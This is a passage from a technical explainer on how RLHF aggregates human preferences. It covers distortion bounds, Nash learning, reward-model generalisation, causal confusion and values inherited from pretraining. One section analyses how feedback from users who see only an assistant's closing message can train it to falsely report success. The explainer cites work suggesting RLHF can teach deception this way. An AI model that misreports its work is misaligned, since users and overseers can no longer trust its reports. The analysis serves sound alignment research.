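$$\Pr[\text{a person prefers } y \text{ to } y'] = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$$

The constant η sets how closely choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it β. Halpern and colleagues use η, which avoids confusion with the β that prices movement away from the starting policy.) For a method f and a population D, with the number of comparisons going to infinity, the distortion is

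$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{D} \frac{\max_{\pi} \text{AvgUtil}_D(\pi)}{\text{AvgUtil}_D(f)}$$

where the maximum runs over the policies that the method could have chosen.

The Pell Grant case shows the effect of η. To fit the scale, suppose the grant information is worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to richer ones, while the alternative is worth 0 to low-income students and 0.1 to richer ones. At η = 5, low-income students pick the information 99.3% of the time, but richer students pick the alternative only 62% of the time because their preference is slight. The information then wins just over half of all comparisons, although four in five users prefer the alternative. At η = 20, richer students pick the alternative 88% of the time, and the information wins only 29.5% of comparisons. People's inconsistency can therefore be useful, because their choices are less consistent when their preferences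 are weak.

This reading of inconsistency depends on the strong assumption that η is the same for everyone. Some people are decisive by temperament, and under this assumption their weak preferences would look strong because they answer decisively.

Even with the assumption, some loss is unavoidable. Consider a population in which 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At η = 5, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data give no clue to which one is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others 0.080. A method can only guess, and with many responses on offer it will nearly always deliver the lower figure, for a loss by a factor of about 2.5. By making the majority's preference ever weaker and adjusting the size of the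 groups, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to η/2 once η is large.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, and when η is large, for some populations it reaches about η, twice that minimum. The same results hold for DPO in this analysis.

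| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the penalty, RLHF is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the starting one, and it can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three responses, a, b and c. Suppose η = 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. On average, a is worth about 0.1 and b only 0.0002, and 73% of people would choose a over b.

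Now suppose that c appears in the data 50,000 times as often as a or b, so annotators almost always compare each of them with c. a wins about 2.23 in 10,000 comparisons with c, and b wins about 2.45 because of its two enthusiasts, so the fit gives b the higher reward. If the starting policy almost never writes c, and the penalty keeps it from learning to, training favours b over a, and users get about one five-hundredth of the average utility that a would have given them.

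Gölz and colleagues report that the loss can be unlimited for a given η when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They see this as a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and the ranking is sensitive to which models are paired.

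### Nash learning from human feedback

A single score per response also can't represent majority preferences that run in a circle. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the standard example in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, with three equal groups of people. One group ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so training on it would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the starting policy.

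Instead of a winner, a developer can look for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. The first step is to record the majority margin for every pair:

$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$$

A maximal lottery can be defined through a game between two players. Each player chooses a probability distribution over the responses and draws one response from it at random. The first player gains the margin between the two draws, and the second loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose expected margin is never negative, whatever distribution the opponent chooses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem for such games implies that one always exists.

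Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the maximal lottery gives A with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9. Against B, the lottery gains 4/9 × 0.2 from drawing A and loses 2/9 × 0.4 from drawing C, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin against A and against C is also zero, while any other mixture would lose on average to one of the three. The Borda count would choose B, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

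When one response beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always chooses it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses this to argue against Borda-style training.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the idea to language models. The developer fits a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The policy then competes against an opponent, usually drawn from versions of itself during training, and training makes it more likely to write responses that beat the opponent's. A KL penalty discourages each side from moving away from the starting policy. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy.

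Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is exactly the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. The argument is short. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival within the same distance of the starting policy. One such rival is the policy with the highest average utility, π*. Although the logistic curve bends, straight-line bounds hold it in place:

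$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14\,\text{AvgUtil}(\pi) - \ell\,\text{AvgUtil}(\pi^*)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Since the left side is at least zero, the average utility of π* is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of π, which matches the lower bound. The corresponding proof for RLHF has to use the bounds twice, once to relate the Borda winner to the pool of responses that annotators compared and once to relate that pool to the best response, which squares the factor. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning would choose a, because its choice depends on how a fares against b, not on how each fares against a response that the assistant can't write.

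This optimal guarantee is still modest. With only two responses, Nash learning chooses the majority's favourite, so at η = 20 it would leave out the Pell Grant information just as RLHF does, giving an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers the population as a whole but not subgroups, such as the low-income students. Near-duplicates also remain a problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, they can affect a maximal lottery, although exact copies don't.

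Researchers also disagree about whether the majority's favourite should always win. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a maximal lottery never gives the second. Xiao and colleagues argue that an assistant could give the second answer 40% of the time. For the three equal groups above, both approaches give each answer a third of the time.

### How likely is the worst case?

The exponential loss depends on annotators comparing responses very different from the ones the assistant writes. Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF does when the two sets of responses match. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) suggests that the Borda count would probably do better in that case.

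*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, proves that it does. The colleagues include Haghtalab, one of the three who raised the concern. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be. When the compared responses come from the starting policy, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, as it does for the best possible method. When they don't, and the penalty is in a range that Oko and colleagues consider representative, the distortion grows roughly as η × B. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting policy, so a thousandfold mismatch makes B about 6.9 and a millionfold mismatch makes it about 13.8.

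This largely removes the exponential result as an objection to RLHF in general. In the usual pipeline, the starting policy writes the responses that annotators compare, so the mismatch should be small at first. It could be larger when a developer reuses comparisons of other models' answers. The conference's lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* overstates the theorem by describing a well-matched assistant as nearly as useful as the best possible one. A loss in proportion to η is small only if η is small. At η = 10, even an optimal method can deliver as little as a fifth of the achievable average utility.

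Xiao and colleagues offer a different defence. RLHF is a form of Borda count, so it can pass over a response that beats all others by majority, but they argue that it works well in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote, so the fitted reward model follows the Copeland rule and ranks a response first if it beats every other in the data. They call this good behaviour largely incidental, since it results from saving money on annotators.

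In this theorem, however, the "majority" for each pair is whoever happened to label it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response to each of nine rivals, and a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair. The response wins all nine labels with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The theorem guarantees that the fit identifies a response that wins all its labels, if there is one, but not that the labels reflect what most people prefer. It also has no bearing on average utility, because a single label carries even less information about strength of feeling than a win rate.

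### When a choice is a mistake

All these results treat a person's choices as a noisy guide to their utility. But people also choose things that don't serve them. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the gap between observed behaviour and underlying preferences the inversion problem.

Suppose annotators pick the longer of two answers 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the longer answer leads by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Perhaps people value its extra detail by exactly that much. Perhaps they value the two answers equally and mistake length for thoroughness, with an error worth 0.85. Any split between value and error that adds up to 0.85 predicts the same choices. A more extreme case is a person who values everything the other way round and reliably picks what they like least:

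$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \sigma\big(-[(-r(A)) - (-r(B))]\big)$$

The left side describes someone who wants A and usually chooses it, and the right side describes someone who wants B and usually fails to choose it. Nobody believes the second account, because we assume that people usually choose what they want, but no number of choices could establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem of separating wants from mistakes in 2018.

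Bradley–Terry assumes that errors depend only on how close the two rewards are. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, by Knox and colleagues, studies the choice of a model for how people judge. A wrong choice can change what a developer concludes. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one poem to another, and 75% prefer one program to another. Bradley–Terry puts the preferred poem 1.39 ahead in reward and the preferred program 1.10 ahead. But if 40% of the annotators couldn't follow the code and guessed, then about 92% of the rest preferred the winning program, and its lead should be 2.40. Christiano and colleagues corrected for random answers, but they applied the same correction to every comparison. A developer who combines easy and difficult tasks in one dataset would need to know how often people guess at each.

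Random guesses cancel out on average, but errors that many people share don't. One common source of shared errors is that judges see only part of what the assistant did. Suppose an assistant tries to repair a large spreadsheet, and the user reads only its closing message. A true report of success is worth 1 to the user, a false one −1, and an honest admission of failure 0. If the user thinks reports of success are true 80% of the time, such a report is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the user prefers it to an admission of failure.

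The user then favours false reports of success as much as true ones. Even if the developer gives the reward model a full log of the assistant's actions, the labels give it no reason to score them differently. On tasks it can't complete, the policy gets more reward by claiming success than by admitting failure. A more suspicious user, who thinks only 40% of such reports are true, would prefer admissions of failure (the claim is now worth −0.2), but would then reject true reports too. *RLHS* (2025) cites theoretical work from 2024 by Lang and colleagues suggesting that RLHF could teach an assistant to deceive when the users giving feedback can't fully observe its actions.

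*RLHS* changes when feedback is collected. A user who rates advice immediately is predicting how well it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction by sounding encouraging. A rating given in hindsight depends more on what happened. Because waiting for real outcomes takes time, the method uses an AI model to simulate the consequences of the user's decision, then collects feedback. In the reported comparisons, assistants trained this way served users' underlying utility better than those trained on immediate feedback.

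AI models stood in for people to give the feedback in those comparisons, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the benefit to real users. Hindsight also helps only with consequences that come to light. The spreadsheet's owner will change their mind if they discover next week that the totals are wrong, but not if nobody ever checks them.

### Asking for more than one choice

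Some of the missing information is easy to collect. In the two populations at the start, the developer could ask each person the same question twice. If each person's two answers are independent given their utilities, they match 50% of the time when everybody is indifferent and 83% of the time in the divided population. With only one answer per person, the developer could not tell the two populations apart. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make indifferent people appear to have strong preferences.

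A second question about a different pair avoids this, and can show what a person would give up. A student who picks a clumsy answer that mentions the Pell Grant over a polished one that doesn't shows something about how much the grant matters to them. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues for models in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In these models, under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people are in the population and in what proportions.

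With that information, a developer can pursue aims other than the highest average utility. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1, so the averages are equal. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first answer. For one person from each half, the first answer gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the second gives 3 × 1 = 3. One comparison per person isn't enough to make this choice, because the win rate is 50% both when everyone is indifferent and when people are evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

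Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources of information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking people for the best of three responses, instead of two, identifies essentially everything in their model, again under suitable conditions. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel, and an annotation tool can record it without extra work for the annotator. However, a slow answer may only mean that the responses were long.

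Developers already have some data that groups comparisons by person. Each InstructGPT ranking contains many comparisons made by one person, but the Bradley–Terry loss counts each pair separately. To use the grouping, a developer must record which judgements came from the same person, even if that person stays anonymous.

The developer must also be willing to act on the result when it goes against the majority. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per person, the minimum distortion of about η/2 still applies to any method that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. Both the Borda count and maximal lotteries meet this condition. To mention the Pell Grant because it matters so much to a fifth of its users, an assistant may have to give an answer that most users would vote against.

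## How does the model score answers that nobody has judged?

The results about Borda counts assumed that each response could be scored independently. A trained reward model computes every score with the same weights, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged. The shared weights can also cause errors even when annotators fully agree.

### How one judgement moves other scores

The simplest case to work through is a reward that is linear in features. The layers before a reward model's last one turn a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the features φ(x, y). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

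$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \theta_2\phi_2(x,y) + \dots$$

Suppose an annotator prefers w to l, and the model had given that choice a probability of p. One training step changes the weights by α(1 − p)(φ(w) − φ(l)), where α is the step size. The reward of any other response z, to any prompt, then changes by

$$\Delta r(z) = \alpha\,(1-p)\;\phi(z)\cdot\big(\phi(w) - \phi(l)\big)$$

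When the reward model is trained on a person's preference for one answer over another, the scores of answers nobody has judged change too. An unjudged answer's score rises if it has the features that set the preferred answer apart from the rejected one, and falls if it has the features that set the rejected answer apart.

Suppose the model scores the wine stain answers using one feature for practical steps and another for background theory. Response A has the values (1, 0) and response B, with its paragraphs on tannins, has (1, 1). If both weights start at zero and α is 0.1, a choice of A lowers the weight on theory by 0.05 and leaves the weight on steps unchanged, because both responses had steps. An answer about a squeaking bicycle chain that opens with the physics of friction now also scores 0.05 lower. Nothing in the training example limits the change to laundry, even though the annotator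 may not object to physics in bicycle advice.

A real reward model has thousands of features, and few match a short English description. In most reward models, training also adjusts the layers that compute the features. For a small training step, the formula still holds approximately if φ is replaced by a list of how much each response's reward changes when each weight in the network changes slightly.

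### Overruling a unanimous judgement

Sharing weights can make the model rank two responses against the view of every annotator. Let three responses a, b and c differ in a single feature, with values 0, 0.1 and 1. Everyone prefers a to b, and 90% of people prefer c to each of the other two. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma(-0.1\theta) - 0.9\log\sigma(\theta) - 0.1\log\sigma(-\theta) - 0.9\log\sigma(0.9\theta) - 0.1\log\sigma(-0.9\theta)$$

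and it reaches its minimum at θ ≈ 2.01. The rewards are therefore 0 for a, 0.20 for b and 2.01 for c, which puts b above a.

| Comparison | Share of people | Prediction with one shared weight | Prediction with a free score for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100% | 45% | 92% |
| c over a | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| c over b | 90% | 86% | 98% |

This reversal can't happen with free scores, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats every rival at least as often as b does and so has the higher Borda count. With one weight, a can score higher than b only if the weight is negative, and then c comes last. At θ = 0, the two comparisons with c push the weight up with a combined force of 0.76, while the unanimous comparison of a with b pushes it down with a force of only 0.05, because a and b differ little in the feature. To turn the weight negative, the developer would need about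 15 times as many comparisons of a with b as of each of the other pairs, and the model's ranking of c would then contradict the preferences of 90% of people.

One could object that the feature is too crude, because no weight on it could produce the ranking of the 90% who put c above a above b. A second feature that separated a from b, such as a factual slip in b, would make that ranking possible.

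Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that the best-fitting linear reward model can rank one response above another when every annotator prefers the second. They construct an example for any loss in a broad class of convex functions, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The failure occurs even though each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward over the same features the model uses, and the developer has everyone's complete ranking.

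The construction uses two features and six responses. Three of the responses are a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two thirds of people give both features a weight of 1, so they rank a, b, c from best to worst. The other third give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so they rank them in reverse. The best fit for these three responses gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. The other three responses are near-copies of these, and adding them barely changes the best weights. The copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value it at 0.01 and c at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But the model gives the copy a reward of about −0.005, lower than c's reward of 0, because it puts almost no weight on the second feature, where the copy is better.

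Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why a reward model's scores can fail to reflect a unanimous preference about a small, rare difference. When people disagree about a pair, the loss penalises large gaps between its two scores, which limits how large the model's weights can grow. Within that limit, comparisons that are more common or involve bigger differences in features have more influence on the weights.

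They also show that a more flexible reward doesn't remove the problem for polynomials of any fixed degree, or for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their weights. Three annotators are enough to cause it in each case. The examples become more elaborate as the reward class grows, using 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they haven't proved it.

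These theorems prove that the failure is possible, not that it is common. In the proofs, the two responses in each unanimous pair are nearly identical, and the model's error about them can be tiny. With a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.005 would change the odds between two responses by only about 5%. The gap of 0.20 in the one-feature case, however, would multiply the odds in favour of the worse response by about 7. Complete agreement is also rare when many people judge the same pair, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles take the place of human voters. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward.

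Training on majority votes doesn't guarantee that a reward model will respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule whose output is linear in the features, and that uses only the majority's preference in each pair, must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Their alternative builds the ranking from the top. At each position, it takes the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both simulated and real data.

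Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to change the data and keep the usual training method. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all differences have the same length. The proof also assumes that annotators' preferences are linear and that at least two annotators differ. Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but covering thousands of dimensions evenly is much harder, and the proof applies to continuous, perfectly uniform data. Even when these conditions hold, the fitted reward can contradict a majority of annotators.

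### When several rules fit the same choices

The one-feature model was too simple to fit the judgements. A large network can usually fit its training comparisons equally well with many different scoring rules, and those rules give different scores to new responses.

Suppose that in every training pair, one response answers the question and repeats some of its wording, while the other does neither. If 90% of people prefer the first response, the model learns a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.20. The data determine only the combined contribution of the two features, so all of the 2.20 could come from answering the question, or all of it from repeating the wording. Both explanations predict every training comparison equally well, but they disagree when a direct answer in new words is compared with an evasive response that repeats the question's wording. The direct answer scores 2.20 higher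 under the first explanation and 2.20 lower under the second.

Training still settles on one rule, and the scale of the features influences which one. Suppose the base model's internal number is 2 for repeated wording and 1 for answering the question, when each is present. If both weights start at zero, each training step moves the weight on wording twice as far. After training, wording contributes 1.76 and answering contributes 0.44, so the evasion scores 1.32 higher than the direct answer. If the base model's two scales were swapped, training on the same judgements would put the direct answer ahead by 1.32.

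Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. At the largest size, the 25 reward models had an average pairwise accuracy of 69.2% on comparisons of assistant answers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, their top-scoring response differed more than half the time. The same was true for summaries and at the smaller sizes.

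These models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's models. The experiment still isolates the cause well, because the reward models had the same design and preference data. Before reward models were used for chat, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported that language models differing only in their random seed relied on particular shortcuts to very different degrees.

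### Causal confusion

Causal confusion happens when a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies what people want. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They knew the true reward in each task and used it to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of robot movements. They then fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained one robot on the model's scores and another on the true reward.

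| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards towards the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward a low signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. Both rules give a higher score for moving the spoon from 30 cm in front of the mouth to 10 cm, but the signed rule also scores a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth higher than one at the mouth. The robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true reward, while the robot that fed the patient properly scored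 124 and 129.

Tien and colleagues generated all the preferences from a single known reward, so they could rule out bad labels caused by disagreement between people. They could also rule out a failure to find high-scoring behaviour, because the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward in all three tasks. The test pairs came from the same kinds of movement as the training pairs, so they couldn't tell from high accuracy on the test pairs which rule the model had learned. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, greatly improved the robot's behaviour.

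*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to give the model the missing information by adding a short reason to each choice, such as "avoids collisions". The method treats the reason as a direction in feature space and trains the model to score behaviour along that direction, with less weight on everything else. When the features that usually accompany good behaviour changed between training and testing, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of competing methods. The method depends on people giving the real reason for their choice.

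Language reward models have the same weakness, and their well-known shortcuts include favouring length and an agreeable tone. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a second network to reconstruct the intent of a prompt from a candidate answer alone. If the network fails, the answer probably contains little that is specific to the request, and training uses this as an extra signal. With this signal, accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons for reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The modest gain suggests that the signal excludes some of the rules a model might learn but leaves many others possible.

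### Values inherited from pretraining

When several rules fit the data equally well, the language model underlying a reward model may influence which rule it learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on the same family of language models lean in the same direction on questions of value.

Researchers introduced a method called exhaustive token search in 2025. It takes a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete response. This ranks all one-token answers without sampling or guessing which ones to test. In the 2025 work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained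 both on the same preference data.

The 2026 study used 54 prompts because the result from a single prompt could be a fluke. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations in wording. The study tested ten leading open reward models from RewardBench, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. To measure values, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated for two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

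When the prompts asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would not show this reversal, because it would rank those words highly for both questions. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart, conventionally a medium effect or slightly less.

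The two groups of models differ in emphasis, since both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens for the positive prompts. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed for the negative prompts. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so these scores may partly reflect the words themselves and not a judgement of their worth.

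### Tracing the difference back

A tendency shared by several reward models could still come from how their developers trained them. Christian and colleagues therefore examined two of the language models that reward models are built from, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They compared the probabilities these models gave to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

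They also calculated the implicit reward from DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, as if Llama had been trained from Gemma. The raw ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average probability of the word:

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.35. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the raw logarithm is five times larger, but the weighted score is practically zero. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words connected with authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure recovered all ten.

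For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token in the step from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. So the lean existed before reward modelling began, and it doesn't seem to disappear in larger models in these families.

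### Can more preference data remove it?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Scores for individual words moved in the expected directions. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

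They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was much smaller with about 100,000 comparisons. That is several times the number of training prompts behind InstructGPT and more than twice the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, so many developers would use far fewer.

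The result doesn't give a general threshold. In an exploratory test, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than those based on Gemma, and the gap remained after 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between publicly available Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models whose developers used more than 630,000 comparisons. But those developers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues' own models were small, and they trained only a limited set of added weights. Training every weight might remove more of the difference, but they didn't test this.

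One-word answers are also very different from what assistants write. Earlier work by Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in short strings of several tokens, but the researchers in these experiments didn't train an assistant to see whether its advice on a career or a family quarrel would change. The experiments show that the same judgements can produce different values in different reward models. Because the researchers didn't ask annotators which words they would choose, the experiments can't show which model is closer to the annotators.

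### Why developers accept the inheritance

A developer could avoid inherited values by starting from random weights, but the reward model would then have to learn English, programming and everything else from the comparisons alone. The preference data are many orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text. In the bicycle example, the judgement about tannins carried over because the network already represented chemistry and friction as the same sort of thing. With random features, the overlap between the two answers would have been unrelated to their meaning.

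*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggests how far a reward model can generalise from a few judgements. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the "preferred" response was the harmful one, starting from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters. They generated the harmful and sound responses separately to make it harder for the models to rely on differences in style. The preference for harmful answers carried over to open-ended general questions outside the training data, while training on a harmless control set had no such effect. Language models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs fell far short of the reward models on the study's measure.

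A thousand examples are too few to teach a network what harm is across every subject. The base model probably already had a broad distinction between harmful and sound answers, so training only had to reverse which kind it favoured. Ordinary preference training benefits from the same distinction, which is why a few thousand judgements about safety can affect how the model handles requests that no annotator saw.

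The same mechanism can produce preferences that no annotator expressed. Annotators comparing recipes and bug fixes rarely have to choose between freedom and love, so their judgements have little effect on how the reward model ranks the two, and the base model's leaning remains. A developer who cares about such a question could collect comparisons that address it directly, and might need far fewer than 100,000. It would also be worth training reward models from two different base models on the same data and looking for prompts on which they disagree, since the annotators' choices didn't determine the scores there.

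## What have trained reward models been found to reward?

For answers longer than a single word like "Freedom" or "Love", researchers have mostly studied easily noticed features, such as length, lists, jargon, how sure the answer sounds, and whether it agrees with the user.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

The most direct test is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the reward changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it with more of the feature being tested. To add jargon, for example, it changed a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

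A rewriter may also make other changes, such as dropping a caveat. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version again to reduce the feature, and compared the two rewrites. The rewriter's habits should then affect both versions about equally. They recorded how often each reward model gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and took a majority vote of three people on the same pairs. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork comparisons.

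### Regressing rewards on named features

Regression works on answers that already exist. For *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features, such as eloquence and harmlessness, in the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then fitted

$$r(x,y) = a_x + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(x,y) + \text{error}$$

where f_k is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 otherwise, and a_x absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt have in common. The coefficient β_k is the extra reward that goes with feature k when the other listed features are equal.

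They applied this to a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, before and after training on the Anthropic data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads by 2.09 has an 89% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 0.81 has a 69% chance. After training, the model rewarded what Anthropic's annotators were asked to judge, but it still gave substantial reward for eloquence.

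Even after training, the model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. Annotators may have labelled some of these pairs oddly. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The lower agreement could also come from a tendency that the two models share and the annotators lacked.

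Regression can attribute a reward model's scores to the wrong feature. Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher, length has no effect on the score, and 70% of long answers are correct but only 40% of short ones are. If the regression includes length but not correctness, length gets a coefficient of 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6.

### Sparse autoencoders

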